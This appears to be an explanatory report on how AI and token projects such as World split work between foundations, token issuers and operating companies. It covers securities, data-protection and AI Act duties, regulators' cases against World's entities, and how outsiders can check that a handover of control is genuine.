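According to Sentient's announcement, the Foundation aims to ensure that no single entity ever controls artificial general intelligence, and that Sentient Labs' work serves this goal. To enforce this against Sentient Labs, the Foundation would need some legal power, such as ownership of the software, a right to appoint directors or a contract that lets it withhold funding. The announcement mentions none of these. An open-source licence on existing models would not be enough, because it would not oblige Sentient Labs to release the next one.

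## Does a separate token issuer help a developer comply with financial law?

A separate issuer can take over much of the paperwork of a token sale, including the disclosures and registrations, but it does much less to shield the developer itself from financial law. Under US securities law in particular, it matters whose work buyers rely on, and buyers of an AI token usually rely on the work of the operating company.

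### The case for a separate issuer

Anyone who sells an investment takes on duties that most software companies never face, such as publishing formal disclosures and satisfying a regulator that the managers are fit for the job. If an AI company with 200 engineers sells a token itself, a mistake in the disclosure document would expose its software and revenue to buyers' claims, and a regulator looking into the sale might examine the whole business. If the company instead sets up an issuer with five specialists, the issuer can write the disclosures, hold the registrations, keep the proceeds in separate accounts and defend any lawsuits. This also gives the regulator a clear point of contact and leaves the engineers free to write software.

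A separate issuer might also sell tokens more honestly. Its directors owe their duties to the issuer, so if they are independent, they can refuse to use a product plan they don't believe to sell tokens. The developer's managers are less likely to refuse if they need the money for next month's salaries.

US courts sometimes respect this kind of division. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), shareholders sued a fund management group over false statements in the prospectuses of funds it ran. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the entity with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under the main anti-fraud rule. The claim against the manager failed because the funds were legally separate and had their own trustees. By the same logic, an AI company that drafted most of a foundation's white paper might escape some fraud claims if the foundation's directors had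 the final say. The protection is limited, because the Court held in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) that someone who knowingly spreads another person's false statement can also be liable.

The argument that a separate token issuer helps a developer comply with financial law is strongest for duties that depend on who made a statement or signed a document, and weaker for those that depend on how the whole project makes money.

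### How the Howey test applies to two entities

In the United States, a company that sells securities must register the sale or qualify for an exemption. Securities include "investment contracts," which the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). A buyer has an investment contract if they invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

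The facts of *Howey* suggest that using two entities may not avoid its test. One Florida company sold strips of citrus grove, and a second company under the same control offered to cultivate the land and sell the fruit. Buyers could hire another firm, but the second company got the contracts for 85% of the acreage sold over three years. The court treated the land and the service contract as parts of one investment.

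Suppose a foundation sells 100 million tokens at $0.50 each. It tells buyers that a separate company will build a marketplace where customers use the token to pay AI agents.

The buyers have clearly invested money, $50 million of it. They would also have done so if they had paid in another cryptocurrency.

A common enterprise usually means that buyers' money is pooled and they gain or lose together. The SEC had at times suggested that it did not need to prove this, but it now accepts that it must, according to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). The foundation in the example puts the $50 million into one treasury and spends it on the marketplace, so every token's value depends on the same project. Having one entity hold the pool while another does the work doesn't change this.

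The expectation of profit depends more on the buyer and the terms of sale. Securities law generally does not cover things people buy to use. A customer who buys $20 of tokens to pay an AI agent this week looks like a consumer, while a firm that buys $5 million of tokens at a discount and has no plan to hire any agents looks like an investor.

The last element weakens the two-entity argument most. Courts ask whether people "other than the investor" do the essential managerial work that decides whether the project succeeds. Those people can work for the operating company as well as the foundation, so buyers are still relying on the operating company's engineers even if the foundation has none of its own.

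The project would fail this element only if buyers depended mainly on their own work or on a network that already runs without a manager. Routine administration by others does not count as managerial work, but finishing an AI marketplace and finding customers for it almost certainly does.

### Telegram and TON Issuer

In 2018, the messaging company Telegram and its token issuer, a wholly owned subsidiary called TON Issuer, raised about $1.7 billion by selling rights to Grams, a token for a blockchain that Telegram was still building. The SEC sued both companies in October 2019, shortly before they were due to deliver the Grams.

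Telegram argued that it had made a private sale to wealthy buyers, which was exempt from registration, and that Grams would be an ordinary currency once the blockchain launched. In *SEC v. Telegram* (2020), Judge Kevin Castel rejected this separation and treated the original sale, the delivery of the Grams and their expected resale to the public as a single scheme. Chapman's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026) describes the same pattern in other cases, where courts examined the transaction and did not treat the token itself as a security.

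The prices showed that buyers wanted to resell at a profit. They had paid $0.38 or $1.33 per Gram, while Telegram's pricing formula implied a price of about $3.62 at launch. To make that profit, they depended on Telegram to finish the blockchain and bring in some of its roughly 300 million users.

It made no difference that TON Issuer was a separate company. The judge treated it and its parent, Telegram, together because buyers were relying on Telegram's developers and reputation whichever company issued the Grams. The judge also found that buyers reasonably expected Telegram to stay involved, even though it had told the public that it would have no duty to support the blockchain after launch and that an independent foundation might or might not take over.

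Being offshore did not help Telegram either. The judge blocked delivery of the Grams in March 2020 and refused the following week to limit the order to American buyers. Telegram abandoned the project and agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to buyers and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

Because Telegram owned TON Issuer outright, the case does not settle what would happen to an independent issuer. A foundation that chose its own directors and could hire a different developer would have a better defence, but it would still have to explain why buyers were not relying on the developer it had hired.

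### What US law says in December 2026

*Howey* remains binding, but the SEC now reads it more narrowly than it did when it sued Telegram. The SEC's new interpretation took effect on 23 March 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has said it will administer its own law consistently with the SEC's interpretation.

Under the interpretation, most tokens are not securities in themselves. A token becomes subject to an investment contract when its issuer offers it with promises to do essential managerial work from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit. It stops being subject to that contract once buyers can no longer reasonably expect the promised work to remain connected to the token. People can then trade the token without following securities law.

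This can happen because the issuer has done what it promised, has publicly abandoned the project, or has done nothing for so long that nobody still expects it to deliver. An issuer that abandons a project may still be liable for misleading buyers. It also remains liable if it should have registered the original sale and did not.

An issuer succeeds by keeping its own promises. If the foundation in the earlier example promises a working marketplace by December, and announces then that the marketplace is working, its token can separate from the investment contract. This is true even if the token's price still depends on the company improving the marketplace every month, as long as nobody promised buyers those improvements.

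The details of the promise may therefore matter more than the number of entities. Under the interpretation, vague promises with no milestones or funding are unlikely to create reasonable expectations of profit. It encourages issuers to publish clear plans, but doing so also makes them more likely to fall under securities law.

Under the interpretation, buyers cannot reasonably rely on promises by unaffiliated third parties unless the issuer authorised the promises or colluded in making them. So if an independent AI company announces a new feature on its blog, that announcement should not turn the foundation's next token sale into a securities sale.

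But the interpretation defines "issuer" to include the issuer's affiliates and agents. Under the SEC's general definition in Rule 405, an affiliate is a person that controls the issuer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Control means the power to direct management and policies through shares, a contract or other means. If the same founders run the company and can appoint the foundation's directors, the two entities are probably affiliates, in which case the company's promises count as the foundation's. A developer that speaks for the foundation under a service contract might also be its agent.

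The foundation therefore has little to offer token buyers while the product is unfinished, unless it uses the company's product plans to sell the token. If it does, it adopts the promises that the separation was meant to keep away from the foundation.

The interpretation also recognises "digital commodities", tokens that get their value from a working network without a "central party". It defines a central party as a person or entity, or a group of them, with operational, economic or voting control of the system. A company that can change the software and a foundation that holds most of the votes could therefore together be a central party, even if neither controls everything.

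SEC staff applied this definition to Canton Coin on 3 November 2026, according to the SEC's (2025) running list of crypto actions. They agreed that the coin was a digital commodity, partly because its lawyers said the Canton Network had no central party. Canton has both a foundation and a company behind it, so having both does not rule out this status. However, staff relied on the facts the lawyers gave them, so a developer whose network works differently cannot count on the same answer.

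On 24 November, staff also said they would not recommend action against an entity called "LabsCo" if it sold project tokens as described in a letter from counsel for Molecule AG. These letters give a developer some assurance about what SEC staff will do, but a token buyer can still sue, and a court could apply *Howey* more strictly than the SEC does.

### The proposed SEC exemptions

On 18 August 2026, the SEC proposed exemptions for sales of tokens that are subject to an investment contract but are not themselves securities. The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) would let an issuer raise up to $5 million over four years under a startup exemption, or up to $75 million in any 12 months under a fundraising exemption that would also require financial statements and continuing reports. Comments were due on 20 October, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). In late November,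 the SEC still listed the rules as proposed.

The proposal's disclosure rules would apply to any "related person", a term that covers the issuer's founders, promoters, employees, affiliates, consultants and contractors. An AI company that builds the product under contract would therefore be a related person even if it shared no owners or directors with the issuer. The SEC's reason is that buyers need to know who can most influence the project's outcome.

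Dividing the project among several issuers would not let it use the startup allowance more than once either. Affiliates would share a single use, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. An issuer using the allowance would also have to certify that it intends to fulfil its promises within four years. A foundation that relies on a separate company would be certifying work it cannot do itself, so it would need a contract that could compel the company to finish.

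The proposal includes a safe harbor for tokens whose investment contracts have ended. According to Manatt's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*, the issuer must have completed or permanently stopped the promised work and must make no new promises of the same kind. The issuer would certify this itself by filing a form, which the SEC could challenge (Fintech and Digital Assets, *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings*, 2026). AI developers could find this hard to manage because they announce new models often. If the developer is the issuer's affiliate, one enthusiastic announcement about the token's future could amount to a new promise.

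The fundraising exemption would also be hard for offshore structures to use, because the issuer would have to be a US organisation with mostly US management and most of its assets in the US. Cahill's *A Giant Step Forward* points out that this would exclude most of the offshore foundations that token projects use and could greatly increase the projects' taxes. An offshore issuer could still try to rely on older exemptions, which the proposal would not replace.

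These proposals may weaken the original reason for setting up many foundations offshore. Miles Jennings of a16z crypto writes that founders often give hostile regulation as their main reason for moving offshore, and no longer think the complexity is worth it. He also warns projects against making a token work like stock in a foundation, since neither current securities law nor the pending legislation would allow it. Adding more entities would not solve this problem for a token that paid holders a share of the profits from a foundation's AI business.

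### The CLARITY Act's control test

Congress has considered a more permanent answer in the CLARITY Act. The bill would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, and move a token to the CFTC once its network qualified as a "mature blockchain system", according to the summary in Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*.

The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025 that defined a mature system as one "not controlled by any person or group of persons under common control". Among other conditions, no such person or group could have unilateral authority to change how the system worked, or to direct 20% or more of the votes.

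Under that test, a founder could not make a network mature just by dividing it between two entities. Suppose an AI company holds 12% of the votes and a foundation holds 15%, both below the limit. If the same founders control both, the law adds the holdings together, and the network fails at 27%. If the foundation is truly independent, each entity can pass the voting condition separately. Control of the software would still need checking, because a company with 1% of the votes might hold a key that lets it change all the code.

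The bill has not become law. It failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026). SEC staff were still deciding individual cases under the March interpretation in late November, which suggests that no other statute had replaced that interpretation.

### Who answers for a white paper in the European Union?

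EU law depends more on which entity is formally responsible, so a separate issuer helps more there. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires a white paper for many tokens. Whoever offers the token to the public or asks a trading platform to list it must publish the paper. That entity must be a legal person and must send the paper to a national regulator before publication. If a platform lists a token on its own initiative and nobody has published a white paper, the platform's operator must produce one.

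The issuer of an ordinary token is responsible for the white paper only if it also offers the token or applies for its listing. If a developer's own company does either, that company is responsible, even if another entity created the token.

MiCA makes the responsible entity and the members of its management body liable for losses caused by an incomplete, unclear or misleading white paper, and no contract with buyers can exclude this liability. A founder who sits on the issuer's board can therefore be sued personally and gains little from the separation. To claim, a token holder has to show that they relied on the faulty information when they decided to buy, sell or exchange the token.

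The white paper must also identify the people and companies involved in carrying out the project, including the development team. Being named doesn't make the developer liable for the paper.

An exchange that draws up a white paper for a token it wants to list is liable for that paper, along with its managers. The exchanges LCX and OKX have each produced a white paper for World's token, WLD. A buyer misled by such a paper could claim against the exchange, but would have no claim under this part of MiCA against Tools for Humanity, which builds the technology. National law might still allow other claims.

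OKX's paper discloses the share of tokens set aside for Tools for Humanity and its investors. But as the conflicting accounts of World Assets show, the entity that signs a white paper may know much less about the project than the people building it. A buyer can sue that entity, but it may not have been able to prevent the mistake.

MiCA's rules on insider dealing apply to anyone who has inside information because of their job, whichever entity employs them. If an engineer at the operating company learns that its main AI agent has failed a test and sells tokens before the news comes out, the engineer has broken the law, even though the company did not issue the token.

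The duty to publish inside information, by contrast, falls on the issuer, the offeror or the entity that sought the listing. If the company learns of the failed test on Monday and tells the issuer on Friday, investors may not hear about it for four days. A separate issuer needs a contract requiring the company to report bad news promptly, which a single company would not need.

### What offshore registration covers

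Selling new tokens to the public requires registration in the Cayman Islands but may require none in the British Virgin Islands (BVI). This helps explain why projects pair a Cayman foundation with a BVI issuer. The table combines the Cayman rules from Chambers with the BVI rules from Maples Group's *The Rise of Digital Asset Funds and Tokenisation in the Cayman Islands*.

| Activity | Cayman Islands | British Virgin Islands |
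|---|---|---|
| Selling new tokens to the public | Registration | Not regulated in itself |
| Selling tokens privately to chosen buyers | Outside the virtual asset law | Not regulated in itself |
| Exchanging or transferring tokens for others | Registration | May need approval |
| Holding tokens for others | Licence | May need approval |
| Running a trading platform | Licence | May need approval |

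These rules cover tokens that are not securities or other regulated investments. The Cayman virtual asset law also excludes airdrops, in which a project gives tokens away. It excludes tokens that only give access to a service if holders cannot transfer them. An AI developer could therefore sell non-transferable credits for its models without registering as a token issuer there, but it would lose that exclusion if the credits became tradable.

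The exclusion for private sales could matter a great deal to AI projects that raise money from a few investment firms. If a Cayman entity had made the World Foundation's $52.5 million sale in July 2026, it probably would not have needed to register, provided it sold only to selected firms.

Where the Cayman rules do apply, the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority checks whether the managers are fit and proper and whether the business has controls against money laundering. In February 2026 it issued market conduct rules for all registered and licensed virtual asset businesses. Registration belongs to the entity that carries out the activity, so if the foundation registers as an issuer and the operating company then starts holding customers' tokens, the company needs its own licence.

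An issuer registered offshore must still comply with American or European law when it sells tokens to Americans or Europeans. Registration gives a buyer some information about the issuer's managers and controls, but none about the AI product, including whether the operating company can build what the white paper describes.

Registration does not change the issuer's limited liability either. If the issuer has already transferred $50 million to a foundation and a developer, buyers with a valid claim against the issuer may recover little unless they have a separate legal claim against the developer.

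### Which duties follow the developer?

Under US law, a developer can be liable for a token sale in several ways even if a separate entity issues the token. Buyers of securities that should have been registered can seek their money back from anyone who counts as a seller. In *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this includes a person who solicits the purchase for their own financial benefit or that of the securities' owner. An AI company that promotes a foundation's token while holding a large reserve of it could therefore count as a seller. A person or company that controls the issuer can also be jointly liable for its violations, subject to defences such as good faith.

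The CFTC can also disregard an organization's formal structure, as it did when it sued Ooki DAO, a group of token holders, over an unregistered trading business.

| Duty or risk | Does it move to a separate issuer? |
|---|---|
| Publishing an EU white paper | Yes, if the issuer offers the token or applies for the listing |
| Registering a public token sale in the Cayman Islands | Yes, if the issuer makes the sale |
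| Paying claims under the token contract | Yes, up to what the issuer owns |
| Registering a sale of securities in the US | Formally, but the developer's work and promises can decide whether the duty exists |
| Telling the truth about the product | Only in part, because a developer that knowingly spreads false information can also be liable |
| Not trading on inside information | No, it applies to the people who have the information |
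| Holding a licence for custody or exchange services | No, if the developer provides the services |

A separate issuer is therefore most useful to a developer that can already sell its token lawfully and wants specialists to handle the sale. A developer that can't would do better to finish the product before selling the token, or to use an exemption and disclose who is doing the work, than to rely on a separate issuer to make the sale lawful.

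## Who answers to data-protection and AI regulators?

A developer has less choice about which of its entities answers for personal data or an AI model than about which one issues a token and signs the disclosures. The main EU laws on personal data and AI assign duties based on what an entity does, such as deciding why to collect data or publishing a model under its own name. A regulator can therefore pursue the entity that makes the decisions, even if a white paper names a different one.

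### Who decides how personal data is used?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to process personal data. Entities that make these decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree who handles which duty, but the people whose data they process can exercise their rights against any of them. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. If it decides for itself what to use the data for, it becomes a controller for that use.

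Controllers have most of the duties. They need a legal basis for using the data, and they must tell people about that use and answer requests to delete the data. Both controllers and processors must keep the data secure.

World's entities have acted as joint controllers, controllers and processors. According to BayLDA (2025), Bavaria's data protection authority for businesses, Tools for Humanity and its German subsidiary considered themselves joint controllers while Tools for Humanity was testing the Orb. When the token launched on 24 July 2023, World's foundation, then called the Worldcoin Foundation, became the controller of the data that Orbs collect. Tools for Humanity became the foundation's processor but remained the controller for World App. The early white paper that WorldDAO reproduces lists the Foundation's role as "data controller" among the steps towards community governance.

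That step has since been reversed. In October 2025 Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary became the sole controller of Orb data from users in Spain, according to a company letter quoted in AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), a warning from Spain's data protection agency. According to the letter, the Foundation no longer takes part in processing data, because a new method anonymises the data once it leaves the Orb. The privacy policy that Tools for Humanity (2026) adopted in July names the German company as controller for the EU, the UK and European Free Trade Association countries, and the US company for everywhere else.

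### Which of World's entities did regulators pursue?

Bavaria's data-protection regulator, BayLDA, addressed all its orders to the Foundation. In December 2024 it reprimanded the Foundation for storing iris codes (strings of ones and zeros that the Orb calculates from a person's eyes) as plain text until May 2024. It ordered the Foundation to delete the data it had collected, let users request deletion, and obtain explicit consent before storing codes to compare with those of later users. World had asked for consent to check a new user's code, but relied on its own "legitimate interest" to keep the code afterwards.

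The Foundation tried to use the separation between companies as a defence. Since May 2024, World's software had split each iris code into two random-looking numbers, called shares. Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary stored one, and Worldcoin Europe, the Foundation's subsidiary in Munich, stored the other. The Foundation argued that the shares were not personal data, because its contracts barred the two companies from combining them.

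BayLDA disagreed. Both companies were processors and had to follow the Foundation's instructions, so the arrangement was much like one organisation keeping two databases under two employees. The Foundation could change its instructions or waive the contractual penalty for combining the shares. The companies were closely linked and used the same Amazon cloud service. The shares still let the Foundation recognise a returning person, which was their whole purpose, so they would have counted as personal data even if nobody could combine them.

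BayLDA suggested that the answer might change if an independent third party held some of the shares on its own authority. Tools for Humanity now says that universities and other publicly trusted parties store the shares. This may answer the objection that the companies are intertwined, but not the one that the system still recognises people.

The GDPR applied to the Foundation through its Munich subsidiary, even though the Foundation was registered in the Cayman Islands and the subsidiary was also a processor. BayLDA reasoned that if the subsidiary's role as a processor changed this, a controller outside the EU could escape much of the law with a simple contract. The orders take effect only once the decision is final, and World appealed to a court in Ansbach the same month. World can keep operating during the appeal, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as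 company overhauls iris-scanning stations*.

Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, acted against the operating company, even though the Foundation was the declared controller at the time. In March 2024 the agency ordered Tools for Humanity Corporation to stop collecting data in Spain and block what it already held, for up to three months. The agency had received complaints that World scanned minors, gave people too little information and prevented them from withdrawing consent, according to *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (AEPD, 2024).

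Tools for Humanity sued over the order, and the Foundation's data protection officer publicly accused the agency of bypassing EU procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator’s ban in court*. JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024) reports that Spain's National Court upheld the order. When the order expired, the company made a legally binding promise not to resume until Bavaria's regulator reached a final decision, according to AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024). The operating company's return to Spain therefore depended on a case against the Foundation.

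In early 2026 Tools for Humanity planned to reopen in Barcelona, offering rewards such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens. Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, warned the company's German subsidiary, the new data controller, that the planned processing might break the GDPR. The company says users keep their own biometric data on their phones, but the AEPD noted that the data appears to be stored inside the company's app, over which the company retains some control. The agency also found that the company had not settled in its risk assessment whether the processing was necessary and proportionate.

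The division had its clearest effect in South Korea, where in September 2024 the privacy regulator fined each entity for its own failings. The Foundation was fined 725 million won (about $545,000) for mishandling sensitive data and sending it abroad. Tools for Humanity was fined 379 million won (about $285,000) for breaching its duties over the overseas transfers, according to The Block's *South Korea fines Worldcoin and Tools For Humanity for data privacy violations*. Asia Business Daily's *Collection and Use of 'Sensitive Information' Iris Codes* reports that both also received corrective orders. Tools for Humanity therefore still bore some of the blame, though less because it handled the data for someone else.

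Kenya's regulator went further in September 2023 and held the two Tools for Humanity companies liable for breaching the right to privacy, even though they were data processors. Worldcoin, the data controller, had ignored their breach, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

A later case in the High Court of Kenya, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), also involved the other entities. The respondents included both Tools for Humanity companies, the Foundation and the token issuer, World Assets. The court barred the Foundation "and its agents" from collecting more biometric data in Kenya, according to the Katiba Institute, the constitutional rights group that brought the case. It also gave the Worldcoin entities seven days to delete the data they held, under the data regulator's supervision, according to the law firm Michalsons.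 An order this broad makes it hard for one entity to continue what another has to stop.

Regulators in two other places ordered World's scanning to stop. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued its order in May 2024. BCLP's *Worldcoin directed by HK data privacy regulator to cease operations* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls the recipient only "Worldcoin", so it is unclear whether the division mattered there. In October 2025 the Philippine regulator ordered Tools for Humanity to halt all processing connected with World App and the Orb, citing invalid consent and excessive use of data, according to InsiderPH's *NPC issues cease-and-desist against World App in PH*. Because Tools for Humanity ran the app, the regulator could stop the whole service without an order against the Foundation.

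### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.

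An entity can have a different role under this law than under the GDPR. Tools for Humanity develops the neural networks that check whether a living person is in front of the Orb, and its US company is the controller of the data it collects to train them, according to Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Notice* (2026). But the company transferred World's brand to the Foundation. If the Orb's AI reaches EU users under the Foundation's trademark, the Foundation might be its provider without having any role in processing their data.

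The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. Those dates became less certain in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. EU data protection bodies were still commenting on the proposal in January 2026, according to the Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2026). The postponement was not meant to cover the duties for general-purpose models.

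### A model published by a foundation

Suppose a US company trains a language model using 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A Cayman Islands foundation publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, under the foundation's own name. The company also runs the model as an online service, and customers pay with a token that a third entity issues.

If the foundation commissioned the model, it is probably the provider, because it had the model developed and put its own name on it. If the company built the model on its own initiative and then donated it, the foundation fits the definition less well, and the Commission might treat the company as the provider, especially if the company was the first to supply the model in the EU.

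The foundation would struggle to argue that it falls outside the Act if it holds a large stock of the tokens people need to use the model. That argument rests on the rule that a model reaches the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and free distribution can still be commercial.

Under the AI Act, the company is the provider of the online service it offers under its own name, and a business that uses the service to answer customers' questions is a deployer. Issuing a token does not by itself give the token issuer a role under the Act, although the issuer may have disclosure duties under financial law.

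The Act exempts open-source models from some duties. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely, its weights and information about its architecture and use are public, and its provider does not charge for access.

The foundation's exemption therefore depends on what the token is used for. If anyone can download and run the weights without tokens, charging for an optional online service probably does not end the exemption. If the licence requires every user to pay in tokens, the foundation loses the exemption.

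The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model is below that threshold, but a successor trained with four times as much computing power would exceed it. The table shows what the foundation would have to do as provider.

| Duty | Weights free for all to use | Licence requires tokens | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
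| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Even with the exemption, the foundation has to summarise data it never handled, so it needs a contract that obliges the company to hand over its training records. If the data includes personal information, the company is probably the controller under the GDPR, because it chose what to collect and why. If the foundation helped make those choices, the two are likely joint controllers.

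### Is a foundation a good counterpart for regulators?

The argument for giving these duties to a foundation is that it can outlast any developer, so a regulator can keep dealing with it after the project hires different engineers. Bavaria's case partly supports this, because a single set of orders to the Foundation covered data held by two companies that had to follow its instructions.

World's Foundation was the controller for only a little over two years before Tools for Humanity took over in Spain. The company justified the change by promising "clear accountability" and "streamlined supervisory oversight", which are the benefits supporters would expect from a foundation. BayLDA has been more constant than either entity. It investigated the Foundation through the Foundation's Bavarian subsidiary, and Tools for Humanity now names it as the lead authority for its own Bavarian subsidiary.

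The duties may instead fall on the entity with the fewest staff and assets. The Foundation told BayLDA that it could not meet the deadlines without enormous effort in staff, organisation and money. BayLDA rejected this argument because the Foundation gave no details and all the data was on Amazon's servers. It added that controllers must design systems that can delete data promptly, which means a foundation cannot use its own lack of preparation as an excuse.

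World's Foundation is not short of money. BayLDA threatened penalty payments totalling €440,000 if it disobeyed every order, on top of any fines. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Foundation raised roughly a hundred times as much in its July 2026 token sale. The Foundation depends more on others for skills, because Tools for Humanity makes the Orb and runs the app. A foundation in this position can promise a regulator a technical change, but it needs its supplier to make the change.

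The GDPR reduces this problem in two ways. First, processors must follow the controller's instructions and have duties of their own, so the company doing the technical work also answers to regulators. Second, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that this means the turnover of the whole economic unit. If a regulator can prove that a foundation and a company form one unit, it can count the revenue of both.

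The worry is more serious under the AI Act, which does not place comparable duties on a company merely because it trained a general-purpose model that someone else provides. The maximum fine for a provider of such a model is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit would be €60 million for a company with €2 billion in turnover, but €15 million for a foundation with €20 million in income, unless the Commission could also count the company's turnover. An offshore foundation that qualifies for the open-source exemption does not need a representative in the EU.

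## How can control be handed over, and how can an outsider check?

Founders who finance a project with tokens often promise to hand control of it to a foundation and later to token holders or users. Such a handover is credible if the founders' company can no longer reverse it alone and outsiders can verify this.

Suppose a company moves $100 million into a multisignature wallet that needs three of five signatures. If three of the signers work for the company, it can take the money back. If only one does, the company no longer controls the money, but outsiders have no reason to believe this until they learn who the signers are.

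### Eight powers and how to check them

A company can give up some powers over a project while keeping others. For each power, the table lists what would prove that the company has handed it over and how companies commonly keep it.

| Power | Proof of transfer | How a company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, code and other intellectual property | A signed assignment; for patents, an entry in the patent register | It transfers existing work but not later improvements, or takes back an exclusive licence |
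| Trademarks and domains | The trademark register; the domain's registration record | An employee keeps the login for the domain account |
| Treasury keys | The wallet's signers and threshold, as the blockchain records them | Its staff hold enough keys to reach the threshold |
| Software upgrade keys | The administrator's address, as the blockchain records it | Its staff control that address, or a second key that can also change the software |
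| Appointment of directors | The foundation's full constitution, including its bylaws | A founder can still replace directors or amend the constitution |
| Budget | The rule on who approves spending; board minutes; treasury payments | It drafts every budget, or signs a long contract before the handover |
| Data | The agreement naming the controller; a record of who can access the servers | It still runs the app or servers that hold the data |
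| Right to dismiss the company as supplier | The termination clauses in its service contract and licences | Nobody else can do the work |

The upgrade keys deserve the most attention, because whoever holds them may be able to undo other transfers of control. Developers cannot normally edit a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), so they often put a second contract, called a proxy, in front of it to forward users to the current version. The proxy's administrator, who holds the upgrade keys, can forward users to different code, including code that empties the treasury or abolishes voting.

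*How to transfer proxy admin ownership to a custom multisig wallet contract*, a thread on a developer forum, explains how to hand this right to a multisignature wallet. The current administrator calls a function to make the wallet the new administrator. After that, anyone can still write and publish a new version, but only the wallet can switch users to it.

An outsider can confirm the change on a block explorer, a website that displays blockchain records. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain services firm, advises checking that the contract lists the new wallet as its owner, then having the signers approve a harmless change as a test. The test shows that the wallet works, but not who controls each key.

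Signers can fill that gap by identifying themselves. *Emergency Brakes*, a page from the crypto project Lido, lists the signers of the project's emergency wallets with their blockchain addresses. It links each address to a social media post and a signed message, which only someone with that address's key could have produced. An outsider still has to judge whether the signers are independent, since five friends of the founder could all prove that they hold their keys.

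Legal powers are harder to check because contracts and bylaws are often private. An outsider might see every payment a foundation makes to its developer without knowing whether the board was free to refuse.

The right to dismiss the operating company is a useful overall test, since a foundation can use that right only if it has most of the other powers. Suppose a foundation can end its developer's contract with 30 days' notice. If it lacks the upgrade keys, a new developer cannot install fixes. If it has every key but would need 18 months to find engineers who understand the code, the old developer can still largely set its own terms.

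### What has Tools for Humanity given up?

According to the early white paper that WorldDAO reproduces, Tools for Humanity gave World Foundation the project's smart contracts, brand, domains, social media accounts and patents, as well as the software kit that lets other applications use World ID. The Foundation and its affiliates manage the community's tokens as they unlock, and the Foundation decides who may add Orbs to the network.

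The list is substantial, but it comes from World itself. Outsiders can check the patents and trademarks in public registers and the smart contracts on the blockchain, but they can't check the terms on which the Foundation buys the company's services.

A step towards community governance can be reversed, as one was when Tools for Humanity replaced the Foundation as controller of Orb data in Europe.

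The practical handover has also moved slowly. In December 2023, Alex Blania of Tools for Humanity and Remco Bloemen, then the Foundation's head of protocol, told Fortune (2023) that they expected the company to become one of many Orb manufacturers, and other developers to be able to verify people without iris scans. They also planned for a DAO to take over decisions from both the company and the Foundation.

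Bloemen complained that the crypto industry defined centralization too narrowly, in terms of software, and said World's definition had to include the real world. By that standard, Tools for Humanity still has a lot of control, because it makes the Orbs and runs the main app.

The operators can also still change the software. World Chain, the project's own blockchain, depends on Ethereum for its security. L2BEAT, a website that assesses such blockchains, reports that World Chain's operators can upgrade its contracts instantly, which leaves users no time to withdraw their assets if they object. Only approved operators can submit the records that withdrawals rely on, so withdrawals freeze if those operators fail. L2BEAT describes World Chain as "not even a Stage 0 project", below the lowest stage on the site's scale of independence from operators.

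### Can World's users instruct the Foundation?

World Foundation's founding documents provide for a further handover to a DAO, which can make recommendations to the directors through a prescribed process. World Foundation says the directors must then "observe, implement, carry out, action and execute with best efforts" what the DAO recommends, so these recommendations are closer to instructions.

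However, the duty is "subject to directors' fiduciary duties and legal requirements". Some such exception is necessary, because the directors would have to refuse if the DAO voted to sell people's biometric data illegally or to give away money that the Foundation owed to creditors.

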